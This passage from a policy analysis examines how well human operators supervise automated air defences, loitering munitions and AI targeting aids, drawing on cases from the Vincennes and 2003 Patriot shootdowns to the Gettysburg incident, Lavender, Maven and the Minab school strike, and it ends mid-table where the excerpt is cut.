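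Because the gun was in manual mode, the accident is weak evidence about the dangers of letting software choose targets, but better evidence about stopping a gun. Even by the longest official figure, a soldier would have had about two seconds to see the gun swing, reach a control and cut the power. A physical stop, if one is fitted, can act in that time even if nobody notices the fault.

### When stopping is the mistake

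Aborting a loitering munition needlessly often does little harm, because the operator can send it round again, but a needless veto in air defence may let a missile through. Suppose a track is either a friendly jet with a crew of two or a missile that will kill 20 people unless the battery shoots it down. If the operator counts every life equally, a veto saves lives on average only if the chance that the track is friendly is above 20 ÷ (20 + 2), or 91%. If the track might be an airliner with 200 people on board instead of a friendly jet, the threshold falls to 20 ÷ (20 + 200), or 9%. The right decision therefore depends heavily on what kind of aircraft it might be, as well as on how doubtful the identification is.

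Losing a defence for a few seconds can be disastrous. During the Falklands War in 1982, the British frigate *Broadsword* had its Sea Wolf missiles locked on to Argentine jets attacking the destroyer *Coventry*. *Coventry* turned across the line of fire, and the system lost its lock. The jets' bombs sank *Coventry* and killed 19 of its crew. An operator's mistaken veto at that moment would have had the same effect.

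Stopping fire on one track is safer than stopping automatic fire for the whole battery. If an operator doubts a single identification and switches off automatic fire altogether, the battery also stops automatically engaging the real missiles in the same raid. Holding only the doubtful engagement lets the battery keep defending against the rest of the raid, but the operator has to select the right track under pressure.

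Fear of making this mistake can also stop people from intervening when they should. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an essay by two American legal writers, predicts that people will hesitate to override a weapon because they doubt their own judgment, and more so as the weapon becomes more accurate. The essay calls on states to encourage justified overrides and penalise unjustified ones that make things worse. An operator with a few seconds to decide may not be sure whether an investigator will later judge an override justified, so the threat of punishment could cancel out the encouragement.

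### Tests of abort functions

Makers often advertise an abort function, but there are few published figures on how well it works. The Jerusalem Post's *IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients* gives IAI's account of demonstrations in which a Harop loitered for several hours and then dived on its target. A successful dive does not show that an operator can abort an attack.

The public evidence is better for redirecting cruise missiles. In January 2015, the US Navy fired a Tomahawk from the destroyer *Kidd* and used information from an aircraft to steer it to a moving ship. The test showed that a missile in flight could receive and follow new instructions. One success is weak evidence of how often the link would work under jamming, and the controllers knew in advance that they would change the missile's course.

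Measuring how reliably a munition responds to abort commands takes many trials. A munition that fails to respond to one command in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one time in 20, testers would need 59 successful aborts in a row. They could reuse munitions across these trials by fitting them with simple landing gear, as IAI did to recover its prototypes, so that they can land after aborting a dive.

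Trials like these would measure only whether the munition responds to a stop command. To test the operators and the link as well, testers would have to give operators a mixture of right and wrong targets without telling them which attacks to stop, and interrupt the link at unpredictable moments. They would also have to count the correct attacks that operators called off, since a crew that aborted every attack would otherwise get a perfect score.

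## Failures of supervision in air defence

Crews have supervised automated air defences in combat for about four decades, and official investigations describe some of the crews' mistakes in detail. In each of the four cases below, American forces shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft after mistaking it for a threat.

| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
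| Patriot and a British Tornado, March 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | An anti-radiation missile | About a minute |
| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | A ballistic missile | Probably seconds |
| USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655, July 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | A fighter descending towards the ship | Under four minutes |
| USS *Gettysburg* and a US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | An unidentified aircraft | An anti-ship cruise missile | A minute or two |

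Excessive trust in machines explains only some of these failures. The Patriot crews believed a wrong identification by the computer, but the two cruiser crews made wrong identifications themselves.

### The Tornado crew's minute

Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a comparison of two shootdowns, that the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission in Iraq and that the first landed safely. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its self-defence rules of engagement when it misidentified the jet.

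The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but that training covered generic threats and did not concentrate on the weapons Iraq had or on how to recognise a false alarm. If the battery's communications equipment had arrived, a minute might have been enough to ask another unit about the track.

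Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and airspace control. None is a mistake by an individual operator. The crew did roughly what the Army had taught them to do, so the shooting is poor evidence that they were unusually trusting.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

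On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistakenly identified a ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre describes the sequence in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the Tornado shooting, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire without a further step. When the apparent missile appeared, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

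On this account, nobody gave an order to attack. The standby setting had served as a veto on firing, and the order to get ready removed it. The operators had to remember the firing mode, the state of the launchers, and what the two would do in combination. A warning that the battery would now fire by itself might have prevented the accident, though reading it would have taken some of the few seconds available.

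### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the board called Patriot a "substantial success". The article also describes a third incident, in which a Patriot wrongly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

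The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to a series of human and machine failures. Electronic identification had worked badly, and Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. SpaceNews reports that the board also thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board said the problem behind the shootings was "not exactly a surprise". It was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it, according to a quotation in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

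The board also noted that Patriot's radars rarely detected an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, but only about one in every 20,000 sorties. The rate per sortie makes the system look extremely reliable, but the share of engagements is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to fire at a missile symbol, because it describes what happened when Patriot fired. It is not the share of missile symbols that were false, since crews did not fire at all of them.

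Because of these proportions, drills can also mislead operators. If every missile symbol in a drill represents a real missile, operators learn to trust the symbol, and may then trust it too much in a war where almost everything in the sky is friendly.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents. The board's complaint about autonomy does not cover these cases. A person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, so switching off automatic fire would not have prevented the errors.

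### Hawley's explanation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for many years, studied its crews after the war. He concluded that they trusted the automation uncritically and without good reason, and he held the Army largely responsible.

In Hawley's account, the Army automated most of the operator's work and then gave too little attention to the work that remained. Crews needed to know when the software was likely to be wrong, but training still consisted mainly of drills with set responses. Hawley wanted the Army to give operators real control over automated engagements and to train them until they were expert enough to use it.

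The second change matters because operators can have formal control of a system without being able to exercise it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

Hawley knew the system and its crews well, but nobody ran an experiment comparing crews trained his way with others. His argument is strongest for the Tornado, because the air defence crew had a minute to decide and investigators thought the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited. It is weaker for an apparent ballistic missile, because even an expert has little time to question whether the threat is real.

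### The *Vincennes* and what Aegis displayed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes* shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reason to fear an air attack because an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s Phalanx gun was on standby at the time.

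Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET brief that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. Their later study of West Point cadets cites the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the claim about altitude much better than the claim about identity.

The ship's data system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily. It was at about 12,000 feet and about 380 knots when Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. But crew members had been calling out that it was descending and speeding up. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data system.

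The radar could not tell an Airbus from a fighter. It received a transponder code of a type that both civilian and military aircraft used, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. One operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The investigators attributed his report to identification equipment that he had left set to the area of the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft. He believed a real signal but attached it to the wrong track, which is closer to automation bias than to algorithm aversion.

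The displays also made the altitude easy to get wrong, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts suspect that a change of track number caused the error. The system had given the airliner a new number during the encounter, and anyone who looked up the old one might have seen the altitude of a different aircraft that was descending.

The investigators put more weight on stress. Once some of the crew were convinced that an F-14 was approaching, they seem to have unconsciously distorted later information to fit that belief. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. The commander of the nearby frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

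"Algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor description of the case as a whole, because people told Rogers that the aircraft was descending. The term would fit if he had seen that it was climbing and disbelieved it. Teaching captains to trust Aegis more would not have corrected the false reports, but a clear display of climbs and descents might have. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, which was long enough for someone to check the altitude twice, but he was directing a gun battle at the same time.

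### The *Gettysburg* and equipment that had failed

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the crew of the second watched a missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

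The *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the carrier's group of ships, which had spent hours fending off drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces. Its screens labelled the jets "unknown", while the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports. According to Shukla's chronology, which is based on the Navy's investigation, the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT, a minute later announced that it was engaging the first, and fired at the second about 40 seconds after that. The captain and two other officers took part in the decision.

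There was evidence against the belief that the first jet was an anti-ship missile. It was flying at 300 knots at 2,000 feet, while many anti-ship missiles fly nearly twice as fast and much closer to the sea. It had also already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

However, several systems that should have identified the jets as friendly had failed. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The ship's identification system had averaged eleven faults a day over the previous week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report these failures to their superiors. The team that had just taken over the watch did not know about the malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship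 had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems too. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

Investigators found that crew members on the *Gettysburg* relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The crew assumed that their equipment would have recognised a friendly aircraft. This overreliance differed from that of the Patriot crews, because the *Gettysburg*'s computer had not classified the jets as missiles.

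To judge what a missing reply means, an operator has to know whether the identification equipment works. Suppose a track is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, hostile aircraft never reply to an identification signal, and a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly ones. If a working system gets no reply, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 50% to 98%. If the system is broken and gets no replies from any aircraft, the chance stays at 50%.

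*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece on the Station HYPO blog, says that the ship's missile system will not fire at a target that gives a valid encrypted reply. If this is right, a fault that stops the ship from receiving replies also disables this automatic safeguard, and a crew that remembers the safeguard may be more willing to fire.

### Who could have stopped the *Gettysburg*

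The carrier group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior forbids it. Officers on the carrier therefore supervised the cruiser much as an operator on the loop supervises an automatic weapon, and had similarly little time to intervene. According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The two shots were less than a minute apart, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

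The best chance to intervene was on the cruiser, before the first shot. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion between the ships and a lack of "forceful backup", which means subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The *Gettysburg* had been with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Shukla reports that its crew had just a few printed slides from the briefing for that night's operation, and that these left out the plan for the defending fighters.

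The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. Punishing the captain may encourage other captains to check more carefully, but it doesn't help a new watch team that hasn't heard about a fault.

### Two cases from Kuwait in 2026

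In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* relays a Wall Street Journal report that early findings pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Many observers had first suspected Kuwait's Patriot batteries. Based on the early findings, the shootings should not be counted as cases of automated air defence, although they resemble those of 2003.

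A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigation recommended no discipline and stated that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. A survivor has asked Congress for an independent inquiry.

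The operators could not have corrected a wrong identification, because their system had no track of the drone. Missing the drone would be an omission error only if someone had other evidence of it and did nothing because no alarm sounded. A supervisor can protect against missed detections only with a second source of information, such as lookouts or another unit's radar.

### The Army and the Navy

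Patriot and Aegis give their crews similar choices between manual and automatic identification and firing. Kahn and colleagues argue in the CSET brief that the Army and the Navy nevertheless taught their crews to rely on these systems to very different degrees.

| | Army and Patriot, up to 2003 | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating rules | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred decisions by people |
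| Identifying tracks | Crews tended to accept the system's identification | Several qualified sailors took part, and could do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills more than judgment | Manuals warned that equipment could fail and made the crew responsible |
| Main example of failure | The shootings of 2003 | The *Vincennes* |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines, and that favouring human judgment also has risks. The first conclusion fits the Tornado inquiry well.

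The comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services faced different threats, and the Army had a good reason to prefer automatic fire against fast ballistic missiles. Each service also had only a few accidents, spread over many years. The phrase "leaning towards the human" describes the Navy's manuals and is a less reliable guide to what a crew will do under attack.

One of those manuals, a 1991 text that Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to check the contact. But it also contains the mistake it warns about. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, it tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy, which would have led a Patriot crew to fire at the Tornado.

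CSET published the comparison in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* fired. The accident happened in the Navy, the service supposedly biased towards people, yet the crew trusted its equipment too much. Habits can differ between ships and change as technology becomes more familiar, so a service's general doctrine is a weak guide to how one watch team will behave.

### What organisations can change

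Senior Navy officers told reporters that the identification problem affected many ships besides the *Gettysburg*. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives. The Navy has not published evidence of how much these changes reduced errors. Repairs are still likely to help more than general advice to be careful, because crews cannot allow for a fault they don't know about.

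The accidents suggest some more specific changes:

- A watch team should not take over until it has heard about every identification and data-link fault, and the display should show these faults beside the tracks they affect.
- Firing rules should tighten automatically when identification equipment fails. Shukla argues that command by negation suits conditions in which all systems work, and that the known faults called for stricter control.
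- Drills should include friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles, in something closer to the proportions of a real war.
- One member of the team should have the job of looking for evidence against an identification, and the authority to announce it.

The last change could have helped on both cruisers, where the track's altitude or speed did not fit what the crew believed. It would work less well if the whole team misread the situation in the same way, and a junior sailor may find it hard to contradict a captain during an attack. The team would have to practise it often.

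Under tighter rules, however, a crew that waits for extra confirmation may let a missile through, and the *Gettysburg* had faced real missiles that evening. Shukla reports that after the accident the Navy sharply reduced flying and made its air defence procedures more restrictive. A force could limit these drawbacks by applying stricter rules only where friendly aircraft are due to return.

### What accident reports leave out

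Investigators can often reconstruct a single engagement almost second by second from recordings and interviews. They can say much less about how often supervision works, because they examine only the cases in which it failed.

In the week before the accident, the *Gettysburg* had about 77 identification faults, or eleven a day, without shooting down a friendly aircraft. The faults clearly contributed to the accident, but they were not enough to cause it by themselves. To find out how dangerous they were, investigators would have to compare the accident with ordinary watches that had the same faults. They would need to make the same comparison for fatigue, poor training and weak teamwork, which inquiries find after many accidents but might also find on ships that have never had one.

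Investigators also know that the track was a jet, so a speed of 300 knots looks like an obvious clue to them. The crew had to deal with many tracks and messages, most of which turned out not to matter.

Secrecy also limits the evidence available. The Navy published a 152-page report on the *Gettysburg* but blacked out many of its conclusions. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the Army's report on Port Shuaiba as nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. Some redaction is reasonable, because details of how a system identifies targets would help an enemy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a crew could have known better.

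Successful interventions leave the least evidence. The public knows about the *Gettysburg*'s third target only because the ship had already shot down another jet, and it is unclear whether someone recognised the aircraft or the crew simply stopped in time. Near misses do not always show good supervision. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone, and according to Business Insider, the missiles failed to reach it because of a technical malfunction.

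Suppose a force has had two wrongful shootdowns. Its accident reports would be the same whether its operators had stopped two other wrong engagements in that period, catching half of the errors, or 198, catching 99%. To tell the difference, the force would need to record every veto and every decision to hold fire, then check what each target really was.

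## Supervision in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces have published few official inquiries into how operators worked in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, opinion articles and press investigations that rely on unnamed officials. Ukrainian pilots fly armed drones and sometimes leave the last part of an attack to the drone, while Israeli and American staff approve targets that decision-support systems recommend. Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used against Iran, cannot attack anything, so they are not autonomous weapons. Their use still shows how human approval works when people have to deal with a very large number of recommendations.

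### Why Ukrainian drones finish attacks on their own

Terminal guidance keeps a small attack drone on course when jamming breaks its link to the pilot just before impact, when the pilot has to make the finest corrections. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS wrote in 2025 that 10 to 20% of attacks succeeded under manual control, compared with 70 to 80% when the drone could steer itself to the target. At those rates, a pilot needs five to ten drones for each hit without terminal guidance and fewer than two with it. These figures are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and they measure whether the drone reached the object its pilot chose, not whether that choice was correct.

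Both sides also fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. The pilot has clear video and full control until impact, so fibre allows much better supervision than terminal guidance does. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Russian forces also hunt the pilots. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. That week was probably exceptional, but the danger is a good reason to want fewer flights for each hit. Terminal guidance alone does not move pilots to safety, because they still have to fly the drone to within a few hundred metres of the target. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate aim is full autonomy.

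### Before and after the lock

A pilot typically flies a drone by video to a place where another drone or unit has reported a target, finds the target on the screen and decides whether to attack it. To lock on, the pilot places a marker over the target and presses a switch. The software then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, which it can do without recognising the object. If smoke covers the target or another vehicle passes in front, the software may start to follow the wrong thing.

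After locking on, the pilot can watch for such mistakes for as long as the video lasts. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in 10 seconds. If a command takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the drone can turn at 30 metres per second squared, the pilot can still call off the attack until the drone is about 39 metres from the target, or 1.3 seconds before impact. In principle, this gives the pilot more than eight seconds to notice a problem and release the lock.

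Manufacturers rarely say publicly whether a pilot can release the lock, and there are no reliable figures on how often pilots do. Pilots also cannot count on releasing it under heavy jamming, because the command needs the link that jamming breaks. In practice, the pilot has to make all the important checks before locking on.

Software that finds targets by itself is less mature. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His remark is fairly credible because he sells such systems and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do, though it reflects only one company's experience. It suggests that Ukrainian commanders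 have a practical reason to keep pilots choosing targets, regardless of their ethical views.

### What is in use and what is only announced

Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment, and people then check the targets and decide whether to attack. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor drone to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. If it works as described, it is an operator-supervised weapon under the American definition. The Cipher Brief presents Octopus as an example of autonomy already in use, but does not report how many interceptions the drone has made without approval or how often it has made a mistake.

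| Function | Status | The operator's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets in video (Avengers) | In use | Checks targets and decides on attacks | Officials' claims in an opinion article |
| Terminal guidance | In use | Chooses the target and locks on | Interviews and think-tank research |
| Armed ground robots | In use | Controls them remotely | Officials' claims in an opinion article |
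| Interception without individual approval (Octopus) | Reported in use; extent unclear | Supervises | Opinion article |
| Full drone autonomy | Government aim | None during the attack | Minister's statement |

Ukrainian officials say that by the end of 2025 drones accounted for more than 80% of enemy targets destroyed. This figure covers all drones, most of which may have had no terminal guidance, so it does not measure how widely Ukraine uses autonomy.

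### Checking 12,000 detections a week

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The Cipher Brief asks at what point analysts become too exhausted to check these detections and approve whatever the software recommends. It does not report how long Ukrainian analysts spend on each detection or how many they reject.

At five minutes each, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, which is a week's work for 25 people working 40 hours each. At one minute each, five people could do them in a week. An army as large as Ukraine's could find 25 analysts, so the total does not make careful review impossible. Bursts of detections during an attack are more likely to cause difficulty, because an analyst may have a few minutes before a vehicle drives under cover. Many detections will never lead to an attack because Ukraine has limited munitions, so analysts can concentrate on those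 that might.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected members. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the military knew from a sample that about 10% of the people marked had been marked in error.

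If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking only the target's sex would remove any women among them but would miss a civilian man whose phone or name resembled a militant's, so it is barely a review of the recommendation.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military requirements. The statement is an official record of what the rules required, but it is weaker evidence of what officers did in the first weeks of the war, when the pressure to find targets was greatest.

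Later reporting casts doubt on the 20-second figure. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and conclude that the reports of seconds-long reviews were "likely incorrect". They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under its rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and give no other figure for how long reviews took. Both sides rely heavily on people whom outsiders cannot question, so the length of a typical review remains uncertain.

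The accounts differ less on the role of commanders. According to +972's sources, after testing the sample, the military gave officers broad permission to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked each person. Longer reviews were also possible, since spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or three weeks for 30 analysts working ten hours a day. If the reviews were as short as the officers said, that was at least partly because commanders had decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable.

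### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in a single program. American staff use it to pick targets, match weapons to them and plan strikes. It includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, Maven helped to identify the most important targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

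The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so the real process was slower and involved more people than that pace suggests. Still, a single officer approving that many targets in one day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, which helps explain why critics doubt that anyone examined every target closely just before the strikes.

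Maven also reduces the number of people who handle each target. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American army corps used it to do with 20 people the work that took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This makes targeting much more efficient, but it also removes many people who could have noticed something wrong with a target, even if their main job was something else.

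Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's lower accuracy is a reason for caution when it picks out vehicles in new images, but it matters little for fixed buildings already in a military database, where the main risk is that the entry is wrong.

### The Minab school strike

At about 10:45 a.m. local time on the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 182. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe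 the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and another at Lamerd. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school on the same day, and munitions experts thought fragments were consistent with one. Just Security, an American law and policy website, notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to have these missiles.

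The school had once been inside the compound of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own entrance and a website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the database went on listing the site as a military facility.

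Several people then had an opportunity to catch the error. Former military officials described the usual process for a fixed target to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. But reviewers who saw only a current image and the old database entry would have had little reason to suspect a school. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison.

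Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform showed that the intelligence was out of date, and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Turkish outlet Harici, also relaying CNN, adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went on the strike list. If this is right, the final human approval served as a way around the alerts.

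Supervisors could do little once the missiles were in the air. The missiles flew to the place the Americans had chosen, so anyone monitoring them would have seen a normal attack.

### Whether AI played a part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, in the Oman Observer). By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to it. Both accounts can be true. People had put the wrong description in the database, and others may then have trusted software to detect the mistake.

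Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Relying on the absence of a warning can lead to an omission error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays the investigation, reports Palantir's response that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies. This suggests that staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform, though it does not show that the earlier software malfunctioned.

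The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, officials saw warnings and bypassed them, and in the other, staff were waiting for a warning. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from Maven, or reached commanders but not the staff preparing the strikes. Better software would help if staff were waiting for a warning, but it might do nothing if officials bypassed the warnings they saw.

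| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN inquiry; press analysis of video and fragments | Strong |
| The database still listed the site as military | Several press investigations with unnamed official sources | Fairly strong |
| Officials bypassed warnings about old data | One press investigation with three unnamed sources | Moderate |
| Maven recommended the site, and staff relied on it too much | One press investigation with unnamed sources | Moderate |
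| AI mistook the school for a base or ordered the strike | None | Not shown |

It is also unclear whether the school would have been hit without Maven. The base was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, so planners could have chosen it from that list. But Maven made it easier to attack 1,000 targets in a day, and Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check them. They also said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts. Any of these factors could have determined whether the school was hit.

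The Pentagon's findings would help to settle this. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to delay publication until after the elections. By early December there was no public report of a release. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both contain provisions meant to force disclosure to Congress.

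### Has human approval become nominal?

Critics argue that a person's approval means little if they could not realistically have refused. Someone who reviews hundreds of recommendations, with seconds for each and no view of the underlying evidence, will approve nearly all of them. The approval may then do more to settle who takes the blame than to prevent mistakes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision of autonomous weapons into "rubber-stamping".

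The group wants a law that would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The law might stop designers from building weapons that attack too quickly for anyone to veto. But five seconds is a quarter of the 20 seconds that +972's sources described, which critics already consider far too short. The minimum would also have made no difference at Minab, where reviewers had a day or more.

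Others reply that operators mostly followed their commanders' rules. Kahn and colleagues take this view of Lavender. An opinion article about Minab in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, likewise blames a deeply flawed targeting process, whether or not AI was part of it. The Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system gives this view some support. It found no evidence of automation bias among military personnel, though they were not working under wartime pressure.

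A simple formula helps to separate the two explanations. If software makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, then:

wrong approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Commanders largely determine *N* and *e* by setting the software's confidence threshold for recommending a target. Reviewers affect *c*. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Confidence required | Recommendations | Share wrong | Wrong approvals if reviewers catch none | If they catch half |
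|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 |
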